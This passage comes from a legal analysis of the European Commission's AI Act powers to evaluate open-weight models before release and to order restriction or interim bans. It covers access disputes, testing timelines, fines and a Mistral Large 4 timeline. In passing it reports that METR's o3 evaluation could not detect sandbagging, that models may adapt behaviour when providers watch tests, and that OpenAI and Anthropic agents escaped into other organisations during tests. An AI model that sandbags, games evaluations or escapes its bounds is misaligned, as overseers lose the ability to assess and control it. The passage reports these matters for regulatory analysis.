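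The press claim is right for some models. As with information requests, the Commission has a plausible case for testing before release if an earlier version is on the EU market, and a stronger one if the developer already sells API access to the model whose weights it plans to publish. For a newcomer's first model, the law does not clearly support the claim. In all these cases, testing is at the Commission's discretion, and no provision makes the developer wait for the result before publishing.

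### The dispute over access

The Commission published a draft of the Procedural Regulation in March 2026 and invited comments. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called the access powers unlimited and disproportionate. It wanted the Commission to start with documents, use an API if those fell short, and seek deeper access only after that. It particularly objected to employee-level access, which it said went far beyond the standard in similar EU rules.

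CCIA Europe's claim that testing should be a last resort fits compliance tests but not investigations of systemic risks. It also contrasted the draft with the Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools", but left out the words that follow, which expressly include source code. Its argument from Article 78 was stronger, since that article lets authorities request only data strictly necessary for their work.

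The final text requires the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" but does not rank the methods of access, so a developer could still argue that the Commission did not need the weights for a particular test. That argument fails if officials want to know whether a model's refusals survive retraining, because they need to be able to change the weights.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported broad access. In its submission, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the institute argued that listing the types of access would prevent long legal battles over what Article 92 allows. It also asked for a testing period that matches the model's complexity and risk, which the Commission could extend, and for access both to the model with its safeguards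 and to versions without them. The final regulation contains neither provision.

The two submissions also disagreed about logging. CCIA Europe warned that switching it off could breach other legal duties, including the provider's duty under Article 55 to protect its model against cyberattacks. Uuk welcomed the power to have logging switched off because a provider that can watch the tests can adapt the model's behaviour to them. Both concerns are reasonable. Without logs, a provider may miss a theft during the evaluation. CCIA Europe proposed controlled test environments that keep the logs, which might satisfy both sides if the Commission held them instead of the provider.

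The secrecy argument mostly concerns companies that never intend to release their weights. A copy of a closed model's weights on a government server could be worth billions to a thief. A developer that plans to publish its weights in a few weeks can hardly claim that they are a trade secret, although its source code and training methods may be. An early leak would still do harm, because the weights would circulate before testing was finished. Officials could reduce that risk by working on the developer's own machines, but this would raise the argument over logs again.

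### Why a test of the hosted product can mislead

Testers who use the ordinary API measure a model together with its refusal training, its filters and the provider's account checks. Little of that protection remains once the provider publishes the weights, so officials mainly need to know what the model can do without it.

API tests can also miss abilities that the model does not display. Outside evaluators usually get only API access, which lets them send questions and read answers but not examine the weights. In its April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. According to Uuk, METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning.

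A realistic test of a planned open release would use the files the developer intends to publish. The testers would retrain the model to stop refusing requests, train it further in a dangerous field, and connect it to the tools a capable user would have. OpenAI did much of this before it published gpt-oss. The Commission has the right to request weights, so its experts could do the same if they had the computing power and the time.

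Using a version without refusals that the developer already has would be quicker. Many developers make one for their own testing, and the Commission could request it as something employees can use. If none exists, a decision granting "access" probably could not oblige the developer to make one. The Commission might argue that the refusals are a technical constraint that materially impedes the evaluation, which Article 2 forbids. The developer could reply that the constraint is part of the model and does not restrict access to it. Testers who had the weights could avoid this argument by removing the refusals themselves, though that would take some of their time.

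### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can have its own staff test a model or use independent experts. Article 4 of the Procedural Regulation gives it three ways to appoint them:

- It can publish a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria. It may put suitable candidates on a standing list and later appoint people from that list without another procedure.
- It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel.
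- It can hire contractors under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

Only the panel route or an existing list or contract is fast enough for an imminent release. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing AI safety, including biological risks and cyberattacks. Contractors already hired this way could start work without a new tender.

Before it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's financial, managerial and contractual ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert must declare any interests. Uuk compares these rules unfavourably with those of the European Medicines Agency, which looks back three years, and the European Food Safety Authority, which looks back five. But Uuk also wanted the Commission to accept evaluators straight from AI companies until August 2028, because few other people have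 the skills.

CCIA Europe objected to choosing evaluators from the scientific panel, whose main task is to warn the AI Office about systemic risks. A member who had issued an alert might not judge impartially whether it was justified. But Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel, and the Commission could avoid the conflict by choosing members who had not worked on the alert.

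Under the final text, a provider may submit reasoned observations about an appointed expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. The test continues while the Commission considers the observations, so submitting them would not by itself delay the test past the release date.

### How long a test takes

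The best public figures on testing time come from independent evaluators. METR had about three weeks with o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini before their release in April 2025, and about four weeks with GPT-5 that summer. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models, after allowing months for earlier ones. METR published useful results from its three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, but called them preliminary. Uuk cites that evaluation and a joint British and American government test of OpenAI's o1 to support the view that evaluations are more thorough when testers have more time.

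Three weeks is a reasonable minimum for testing. If consulting the Board, opening access and writing up the results each take one more week, which is optimistic for a first attempt, an evaluation on the systemic-risk ground takes 42 days. On the compliance ground, officials must also request information and study the answers. The AI Office was still reviewing its first replies after 48 days, and at that pace the total rises to 90 days.

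The table applies these figures to the two earlier examples of a 5 × 10^25 FLOP training run. In both, the notice arrives on day 14. The Commission can consult the Board and arrange access during training, but testing starts only after pre-training ends.

| Size of cluster | Pre-training ends | Result on the systemic-risk ground | Result on the compliance ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips | Day 72 | Day 100 | Day 104 |
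| 100,000 chips | Day 14.5 | Day 56 | Day 104 |

If the developer spent 60 more days refining the model, it would be ready to publish on day 132 with the smaller cluster and on day 74.5 with the larger one. With the smaller cluster, the Commission could finish before publication on either legal ground. With the larger one, it would finish about 18 days early on the systemic-risk ground but a month late on the compliance ground. The ground officials choose on the day of the notice could therefore decide whether they have a result before publication.

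These figures make the Commission's position look better than it is, because the model changes a lot during those last 60 days. The later stages of training often add the skills that worry officials most, such as using tools and solving long problems. Early tests would show roughly what to expect, but officials would have to repeat the most important ones on the nearly finished version. Choosing the tests during training and having the experts ready would give them more time for this.

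### Staff and technical skill

A single unit of the AI Office, A3, supervises the most capable models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives its staff as 36 in late July 2026, while tportal gives 37. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen, in her parliamentary reply, put the number at over 40 and said most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That background is better suited to testing a model's hacking ability than its biological knowledge, and the Commission would probably need outside experts for the biological tests.

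The whole AI Office had about 145 staff in early August, according to a Commission official quoted in the Swedish news report *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) does not make clear whether the 38 extra staff announced in July had already started work. If they had not, the total would rise to about 183.

Most outside estimates of the staff needed are far higher. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet, also quoted by Dagens PS, thinks that supervising the most powerful models probably takes more than 150 people. A report by the policy organisation Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The German MEP Axel Voss asked for 200 in the safety and compliance units alone, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported.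 Pour Demain and Voss both campaign for strict enforcement, and none of these figures is an estimate of how many people a single evaluation needs. Even a unit of 36 could run a test that takes six people four weeks, but it could not run several at once, because the same staff also read Model Reports and check answers to information requests.

Recruitment is probably harder to fix than the budget. Private AI companies pay far more than the Commission's fixed salary scales allow. According to tportal, A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in EU telecoms policy, but no direct background in AI safety. Simon Möller, the unit's AI safety lead, came from Google. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 and has since left.

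Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers, competes with the AI Office for staff. Transformer reported in 2025 that at least two AI Office employees had moved there that year. The institute started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. Unlike the institute, the AI Office can compel a developer to give it access to a model, but it has fewer resources to use that power.

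The AI Office is also trying to raise the standard of the evaluators that providers hire. In October 2026, it published the European Commission workshop report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Evaluators from 19 organisations took part in the workshop. This work concerns tests under Article 55 and the Code, but the Commission could use similar criteria to choose its own experts.

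In late November, the Office began looking into embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to its employees'. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027 and asks how long such evaluators should stay and whether they should see models used only internally. Evaluators already inside a company would not have to spend the first weeks arranging access, and could follow a model through its last stages of training. The call does not present these evaluators as experts under Article 92, and the Office was still asking how the arrangement should work.

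### No public evaluation by December 2026

No evaluations under Article 92 had become public by early December, four months after the Commission gained the power to conduct them. The most likely subjects were OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations during tests. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies.

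Virkkunen told ECO that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. These were good reasons to go beyond a better questionnaire, because an independent test might uncover some of the facts that a company does not know and so cannot report.

According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Its officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. These proceedings can lead to a fine and do not require the Commission to test a model. The Procedural Regulation also allows the Commission to test a model before opening proceedings.

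## Ordering a developer not to publish

If the Commission learns before release that a model is dangerous, it has two legal means of stopping the upload. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can request that a provider change, restrict or withdraw a model. Under Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation, it can order interim measures, urgent and provisional orders that precede any final finding of an infringement. This second power took effect when the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Parliament and Council adopted Article 93 as part of the Act, but the Commission wrote Article 5(3) itself, and the technology industry disputes its right to do so.

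### What Article 93 allows

The Commission may use Article 93 "where necessary and appropriate", in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 93*. The preconditions depend on what it requests:

| Request | What must come first | Possible use before a release |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with Articles 53 and 54 | A duty that the provider has not met | Obtaining documentation, or the appointment of an EU representative |
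| Mitigate a systemic risk | A Commission evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Stronger safeguards, or perhaps keeping the weights private |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Nothing more specific | Blocking or limiting the release, if "restrict" covers a first release |

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one of these requests.

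The request to comply under Article 93 covers the paperwork duties in Article 53 and the representative in Article 54, but not notification under Article 52 or the safety duties in Article 55. If a developer skipped its safety evaluation, the Commission could fine it but could not use this request to make it do the evaluation.

The Commission can request mitigation only after its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. A report from the developer is not enough, even if it describes a serious danger in detail, but the developer need not have broken any rule. For open weights, the most effective mitigation may be to keep the files private, and the Commission could request that. The developer could object that Article 93 deals with limits on release separately, so a ban on publication cannot count as mitigation. The Commission could avoid that argument by citing both the mitigation provision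 and the one on limiting release.

Article 93 does not require a breach or an evaluation before the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* includes the related recital, which describes all these requests as ways of enforcing providers' obligations. A developer that had met every obligation would cite the recital to argue there was nothing to enforce. The Commission could answer that a recital cannot add a condition missing from the article. The Commission would still have to show that the request was necessary, which would be difficult without test results.

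### Whether "restrict" covers a first release

A model can be withdrawn or recalled only once it is in circulation, so only the word "restrict" could cover a model that has not been released. Making a model available means supplying it, whether for the first time or later, so on a plain reading the Commission can restrict the first supply.

Developers have two counter-arguments. One is that Article 93 applies to providers, which on the strict reading excludes a developer that has never placed a model on the market. The other is that "restrict" means to limit, and a complete ban goes further than that. The European Commission's *Article 83*, on high-risk AI systems with formal defects such as missing documentation, summarises the authorities' options as "restrict, prohibit, recall, or withdraw". Parliament and the Council included prohibition in Article 83 but left it out of Article 93.

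The omission matters less for a model that the developer already sells through an API. The Commission could request that the developer keep offering the model through the API without publishing the weights. This is a restriction in the ordinary sense, and the developer is plainly a provider. A request to hold back a newcomer's first model would face both counter-arguments. The Commission could reply that delaying publication until certain tests are complete is still only a restriction, so a request with an end date would be easier to defend than an indefinite one.

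### Dialogue, commitments and the time they take

Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the model has systemic risk, the provider can offer to mitigate it, and the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. A developer might promise to open an API six months before publishing the weights, or to publish only a version trained without dangerous biological texts. This would give both sides some certainty, and the Commission would not need to establish whether "restrict" covers a first release.

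The sanction for breaking such a promise is weak. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure that the Commission has requested, but mentions binding commitments only as a factor in setting the amount of a fine. Under Article 6 of the Procedural Regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments, but by then the weights would be public. Parliament and Council were stricter with AI systems in the 2026 Omnibus. In the text from the Future of Life Institute, operators supervised by the AI Office can be fined for breaking commitments and charged for each further day the breach continues.

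A developer may publish while it is talking to the AI Office, so an official who opens a dialogue two weeks before a launch needs to ask the developer first for a promise to wait.

A formal request takes time too. Article 94 (reproduced in Prighter's *Article 94*) gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's general law on market surveillance, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Before taking the measure, it must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In the earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster, the Commission had its own test results on day 56 and the developer was ready to publish on day 74.5. If officials sent the developer their draft request on day 56, the hearing period would end around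 day 70, leaving them four or five days to consider the response and issue the request.

### When the Commission may order an interim measure

Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation lets the European Commission order interim measures by decision. The Commission gives one example, "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It does not have to hold a structured dialogue or carry out an evaluation first, and it need not consult the Board, as it must before an evaluation. But there must be urgency, a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and the Commission must act before it opens formal proceedings.

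Urgency is easiest to show for open weights with a fixed publication date. If the developer planned to offer only an API, the Commission would have a weaker case, because it could still act after the launch. It would also struggle to show urgency if the developer had not yet decided to publish, or if the release were six months away, which would leave time to use Article 93.

The damage must threaten health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must be serious, but Article 5(3) doesn't require it to be irreparable. The same is true of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. But EU competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, require a risk of serious and irreparable damage.

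The Commission can act on a risk without waiting for someone to misuse the model, but it can't act on speculation. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the EU's General Court accepted a precautionary ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, but held that authorities may not base such a ban on a purely hypothetical risk. A developer would probably argue that comparable models are already free to download and that one more adds little danger. The Commission would need evidence of what this model can do that the others can't, ideally from tests run with its refusals removed.

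A prima facie finding means that the evidence points to an infringement before the full investigation. Competition law has the same condition, and *Revival of Commission Interim Measures?* (Vesterdorf, 2019) describes how the courts have applied it. In *La Cinq* (1992), the General Court held that the Commission had been wrong to demand a "clear and flagrant" infringement, because a preliminary finding doesn't need the certainty of a final one. Bo Vesterdorf, a former president of that court who decided one of the leading cases, nevertheless thinks the Commission must show that an infringement is more likely than not, since the company is still presumed innocent.

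Article 5(3) applies only "before opening proceedings", meaning the formal proceedings that can end in a fine. By contrast, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act allow interim measures as part of proceedings. The timing in Article 5(3) helps when there is little time to act, because an official can get an order first and prepare the case for a fine later. But once the Commission opens a formal case against a developer, it might no longer be able to issue an urgent order over the same conduct. Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, called this limit arbitrary and asked the Commission to remove it. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* quotes the same words from the draft, so the Commission kept them.

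Article 5(3) also sets no maximum duration for an order and doesn't specify what happens to it once proceedings open. Orders under the two platform laws run for a specified period, which the Commission may renew. A developer could argue that an open-ended ban is no longer interim, or that it lapses as soon as proceedings begin. The Commission should put an end date in the order.

### What a developer can breach before release

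The requirement of an infringement is the most difficult one to meet before publication, because many of the Act's duties may not apply yet.

| Duty | Can a developer breach it before release? | Value as the basis for an order |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission (Article 52) | Yes | Clear in law, but a missing notice is little evidence of danger |
| Answer a request for information (Article 91) | Yes, if the Act already allows the request | Good, especially if the developer hid safety results |
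| Give access for testing (Article 92) | Yes, if the Act already allows the evaluation | Good, because officials cannot check the risk without access |
| Evaluate the model and mitigate its risks (Article 55) | Only on the lifecycle reading, or if the model is already on the market | Closest link to the danger, but open to legal challenge |
| Appoint an EU representative (Article 54) | Only by releasing the model without one | None until release |

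Article 5(3) does not expressly require the infringement to cause the danger. A missing notice and an alarming test result from another source could therefore satisfy both conditions. A court would still ask whether the order was proportionate. If the only breach was a late notice, the natural remedy would be to send it, and the Commission would struggle to justify keeping the model off the market for long after that.

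A developer's refusal to let the Commission test a model would be a stronger basis for an order. The refusal would be the infringement, but it would also deprive officials of their best evidence of serious damage. They would have to infer the danger from the developer's own reports, tests of an earlier version or information from an employee. A developer could obstruct the Commission and then complain that officials had proved nothing. Courts might let officials rely more on inference in that situation, though the developer would still be entitled to see their reasons.

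Timing also limits this approach, because a developer breaches a request or an access decision only when the deadline passes. If the Commission gives a developer ten days to provide access and the launch is in eight, there is no infringement before publication. A very short deadline would solve that problem, but a court could annul an order if it found that officials had made the request only to create a breach.

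The Commission might also try to act on an infringement that has not happened yet, such as the planned release of a model without any risk assessment. The example of preventing a model from reaching the market suggests that the Commission had this kind of case in mind. But Article 5(3) requires a finding "of an infringement", which ordinarily means one that already exists. The example makes sense on that reading too, because a developer can fail to notify or to give access before release.

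### A dangerous model from a developer that follows the rules

Suppose again that a developer finds its model gives real help with cyberattacks, records the finding and plans to publish the weights anyway. It has also notified the Commission on time, answered every question and given officials full access, and the release is three weeks away.

To order an interim measure, the Commission would have to find that the developer had not done enough to mitigate the risk under Article 55. Because the article sets no acceptable level of risk, the Commission could argue that publishing a model with a known dangerous ability and easily removed safeguards is not adequate mitigation. The developer would reply that it has a duty to mitigate risks, not eliminate them. If it had signed the Code and followed its own approved framework, it could also argue that the Act lets it rely on the Code to demonstrate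 compliance. The Commission might win, but it would be making its argument for the first time and would have only three weeks to do so.

Article 93 suits this case better because it lets the Commission request mitigation or restriction even if the developer has not breached the Act. If the Commission has already evaluated the model, it can request mitigation based on its findings. If it has only the developer's results, it can request a restriction, for which the conditions are vaguer. The developer could refuse, but it would risk a fine.

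Article 82 expressly requires national authorities to act against a high-risk AI system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Parliament and the Council did not include a similar article for models. A court could infer that they wanted the Commission to leave compliant models alone, or it could conclude that Article 93 already covered such models.

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is harder to stop, because its developer has no safety duties to breach until the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. On the lifecycle reading, a developer with no risk assessment would be in breach almost as soon as it learned of the designation, and an interim measure could follow. A judge might well object that the Commission had created the infringement by leaving the developer no time to comply. A request to restrict the model would again be safer, since Article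 93 also covers models without systemic risk, but the Commission would have to show the danger without having tested for it.

### Whether the Commission could give itself the power

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete Article 5(3) from the draft. It argued that the AI Act and the market surveillance regulation provide such powers only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements. The Court of Justice accepted that principle in *Parliament v Commission* (2014), holding that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not amend or supplement it.

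The Commission based the Procedural Regulation on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act. Article 92(6) concerns evaluations, which an interim order does not need. Article 101(6), as quoted by the Commission, requires it to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to fines. An interim order is hard to describe as an arrangement for those proceedings because it comes before them, and it is not a safeguard for the company it restricts. The Procedural Regulation's description of its subject matter omits interim measures, and none of its recitals explains them. The closest is recital 2, which mentions only the possibility to "undertake investigations and request measures" before proceedings open, and this sounds like Article 93.

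The Commission's best argument comes from the Court of Justice's decision in *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). A Belfast dealer complained that the camera manufacturer Hasselblad had cut off its supplies, and asked the Commission for an urgent order to restore them. The Commission replied that it had no legal basis for such an order. Regulation 17, the competition law of the time, allowed it to order companies to end an infringement but did not mention interim measures.

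The Court disagreed. It reasoned that, during an investigation, damage could occur that no final decision could repair. It said the Commission should exercise its power to decide in the most effective way and could do so in stages, so it could order protective measures before the final decision. Hasselblad had argued, much as CCIA Europe does now, that such a broad power needed an express provision. The British Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, later told the House of Commons that the ruling had not extended the Commission's powers, because Regulation 17 already gave it this one (UK Parliament, *HC Deb 26 March 1980 vol 981 c565W*, 1980).

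The comparison with open weights is close because publishing them causes the kind of harm that a final decision cannot repair. But in *Camera Care*, the Court derived the Commission's power to order interim measures from its power to order the same kind of measure in a final decision. In *Ford v Commission* (1984), the Court annulled an interim order to resume deliveries of right-hand-drive cars because the order went beyond anything the final decision in that case could have covered. Proceedings under Article 101 of the AI Act can end only in a fine, so by this logic they cannot support a temporary ban on publication.

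Article 93 is a more promising basis for an interim power, because it lets the Commission restrict a model permanently, and a temporary restriction could be a step towards that. Developers could object that *Camera Care* concerned binding decisions, which the Court distinguished from recommendations, whereas Article 93 uses the word "request". But developers can be fined for not complying, which makes these requests much closer to decisions. A harder objection is that an interim power derived from Article 93 can go no further than Article 93 itself. If "restrict" does not cover a newcomer's first release, an interim order cannot cover it either, regardless of what Article 5(3) adds about preventing a model from reaching the market.

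CCIA Europe can also point out that, since 1980, legislators have included an express power to order interim measures in Regulation 1/2003, the present competition law, and in both platform laws of 2022. They left it out of the AI Act, which they negotiated soon afterwards. In the 2026 Omnibus, they gave the AI Office the full powers of a market surveillance authority over certain AI systems, including powers to inspect premises and impose daily penalties, but did not change Article 93. The omission is evidence against an implied power, but it is not conclusive. The Court found such a power in Regulation 17 in 1980, even though European coal and steel law already gave the Commission a firmer basis for interim measures than general competition law did.

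Uuk supports Article 5(3), arguing that EU product safety law depends on the ability to act quickly and that the precautionary principle justifies acting on serious risks. These are good reasons for having the power, but they do not establish that the Commission could create it by implementing regulation. Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to Article 93.

A court would probably accept a short interim order against a model the developer already offers in the EU, treating the order as a first stage of a restriction under Article 93. The court would be much less likely to accept an order that was based only on Article 101(6) or that blocked the first model of a developer with no presence on the EU market. The Commission can improve its chances by citing Article 93 in the order.

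### Hearings and open models

CCIA Europe also complained that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard. That article doesn't, but Article 94 of the Act gives model providers the rights in the market surveillance regulation, including the right to be heard, and an implementing regulation cannot take them away. The market surveillance regulation lets an authority skip the prior hearing for urgent reasons of health, safety or other public interests, provided that it hears the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly reviews the measure.

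Article 5(3) uses almost the same words for its grounds of urgency. The Commission seems to have taken the phrase from a rule about when a hearing can be postponed and made it a ground for the order itself, so the exception may apply to most interim measures. CCIA Europe asked for Article 5(3) to include the hearing rights and to require a "direct and immediate" risk, but the final text does neither.

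In competition cases, the Commission has usually heard the company first. It sent the chipmaker Broadcom its objections on 26 June 2019 and ordered interim measures 16 weeks later, on 16 October. That was its first such order since 2001. An official with three weeks before a release would have to move far faster, either by completing the hearing in a few days or by holding it after the order.

A regulator can sometimes get a result sooner by threatening an order than by issuing one. On 22 April 2024, the Commission told TikTok that it intended to use the Digital Services Act to suspend a rewards programme in the TikTok Lite app. TikTok suspended the programme two days later and promised in August not to bring it back to the EU. The Commission had an express power to order the suspension, and TikTok depended on the European market. A developer that gives away weights and earns nothing in Europe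 would have less reason to comply.

CCIA Europe also objected that interim measures could be technically unworkable, especially for open-source models, and could affect the many applications built on a model. This is a fair criticism of an order made after publication, but before publication the developer can comply by not releasing the weights, and few outsiders depend on the model yet. Uuk asked the Commission to confirm that interim measures also apply to models already on the market. That would be useful for hosted models, but for open weights, interim measures can do the least after publication.

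### If the developer ignores the order or goes to court

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for infringing the Act, mishandling a request for information, ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, or refusing access to a model. It does not mention interim measures, and an order under Article 5(3) of a different regulation doesn't clearly fit any of these grounds. Competition law and both platform laws expressly provide fines for disobeying an interim order. The Commission could still punish the underlying infringement, or draft its order so that it also counts as an Article 93 request, in which case the fine for ignoring one should apply.

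The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and its effect varies widely between developers. The percentage sets the limit for companies with more than €500 million in turnover, so one with €100 billion risks up to €3 billion. A laboratory with €20 million in turnover risks up to €15 million, three-quarters of its annual turnover. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing might accept a €15 million fine for a prominent release.

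Fines also come late, because the provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The draft allowed 14 days, and CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. Even if the Commission sent its findings on the day a developer published in defiance of a request, it could not fine the developer for about three weeks. In practice, the case would probably take many months, and the developer could then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

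The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. A developer that expects to do business in Europe during that time has a reason to obey even an order it considers unlawful. But the EU can enforce payment only against assets within its reach, so a developer in Hangzhou with no European subsidiary or customers could ignore the fine.

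A developer that wanted to publish lawfully would have to ask the EU courts to annul the order, which takes years, and to suspend it in the meantime. Vesterdorf explains that an applicant can show a prima facie case fairly easily, because it need only persuade the judge that the Commission's decision might be illegal. Urgency is much harder to show, because the developer would need to establish that a delay would cause it serious harm that money could not repair. The Commission could also point out that suspending the order would let the developer publish the weights, which could not be undone.

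In 2001, the Commission ordered the data company IMS Health to license its system for dividing Germany into sales regions to competitors, and Judge Vesterdorf suspended the order. That order would have changed the market, whereas a ban on publishing weights preserves the existing situation, so even a legally doubtful ban would probably survive the first months of litigation. Competitors could overtake the model during those months, and Vesterdorf warns that frequent interim measures could discourage companies from investing in new products.

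A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only requested information about the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins. At that point it had not used Article 93 or interim measures.

### An EU order and a worldwide release

Both powers concern supply on the Union market, so the Commission has no clear basis for forbidding a Californian developer to publish weights in the United States.

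A developer could try to comply by blocking downloads from European internet addresses and excluding EU users in its licence. People in the EU could get round the block within minutes, or download the files once someone uploaded them elsewhere. The Commission might then dispute that the developer had kept the model off the EU market, as it could whenever a licence excludes EU users. The best outcome for officials would be for the developer to decide that a separate European policy was not worth the trouble and postpone the release everywhere.

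### What withdrawal and recall achieve after publication

If an order arrives after publication, the provider can still delete the files from its own pages, close its API in the EU, stop issuing updates and warn companies that have built on the model. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Recall means getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling it, and a provider can't do any of these to weights on someone else's computer.

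Once a provider has published a model's weights, it often cannot withdraw permission to use them. Apache 2.0, one of the most common licences for open models, is expressly irrevocable. A company that lawfully downloaded the model keeps its licence after the provider deletes the files. More restrictive licences let the provider end the permission if the user breaks the terms, but a Commission order against the provider is not a breach by the user.

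A repository such as Hugging Face is not the provider of models that others upload, so the Commission cannot direct an Article 93 request or an interim measure at it. The provider can remove its own page there, but not the copies and modified versions under other people's accounts. Officials could try the Digital Services Act, under which hosting services must have a procedure for reporting illegal content and may be liable if they ignore a well-founded report. The Act's definition of illegal content includes information that breaks EU law in connection with an activity such as selling products. It is unclear whether this covers weights that the Commission has ordered the provider to withdraw. Even if it does, the repository would still have to find versions that other users had renamed, compressed or merged with other models.

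An order against the model's developer does not bind European companies that have built the model into their products. A software firm in Lyon could keep running the model on its own servers. The firm is the provider of its own AI system, so national authorities can act against that system if it presents a risk or breaks the rules for its category, but they would have to do this product by product. Many firms would probably stop using the model before authorities acted, because customers and insurers would ask about the order and the model would no longer receive security fixes. The order would therefore mainly affect companies with a reputation to protect, which are the least likely to use the model for an attack.

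Neither power reaches copies outside the EU. Servers in other countries can keep offering the files, and file-sharing networks don't need a central server. The Commission's order would still give it grounds to fine the developer for later uploads in the EU, and would warn the developer about its next model.

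## Four releases followed day by day

How many days officials have before publication depends on the release. The first case below is a real release from October 2026, the second borrows only its date from one, and the other two are imaginary. In the tables, a minus sign means days after the weights became public, and "assumed" marks a date that rests on a guess. All the calculations use the same optimistic assumptions about the Commission's pace:

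- the Board takes one week to give its opinion, and the provider takes another to open access;
- a test takes three weeks, and writing up the results takes one more;
- the provider has 10 working days to respond to a draft request under Article 93;
- officials start each step on the first possible day.

### Mistral Large 4: an API first, the weights later

Mistral, the French developer that signed the Code, opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026. CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals* gave 27 October as the planned release date for the weights. They appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, so the model was on the market for 23 days before anyone could download it, two days longer than planned.

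Mistral's documents do not reveal how the model is classified under the Act, as news.at points out, and no published FLOP figure has been found. The press coverage allows a rough estimate. The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push* reports 4,000 Nvidia chips over two months, while Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* gives 3,800 and identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each has a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 3,800 of them ran for 60 days at 40 per cent of that peak, the hardware-based formula gives

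3,800 × 5.2 million seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

At 20 per cent, the total would be almost exactly 10^25. The architecture-based formula could give a lower figure. The model has a trillion parameters but uses only about 49 billion for each token, so Mistral would have needed about 34 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold in pre-training alone. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens for its 2024 V3 model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers, would add to the total. A figure above 10^25 is therefore plausible but not established.

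The table assumes that the model is above the threshold, that training began two months before the preview, and that Mistral notified the Commission two weeks after that.

| Earliest date | What the AI Office knows | Power it could use | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August (assumed) | The estimated computation | Request for information on the computation and the release date | 70 |
| 6 October | The model is on the market and the weights are due on 27 October; test results, if the Model Report is on time | Request for further evidence; decision to evaluate; draft request to restrict the model to the API | 23 |
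| 20 October (assumed) | Nothing new, but access is open | Testing of the preview begins | 9 |
| 27 October | The Model Report, if Mistral used the full permitted delay | Request for more samples; interim measure, if the report pointed to an infringement | 2 |
| 29 October | The weights are public | Testing of the downloaded files | 0 |
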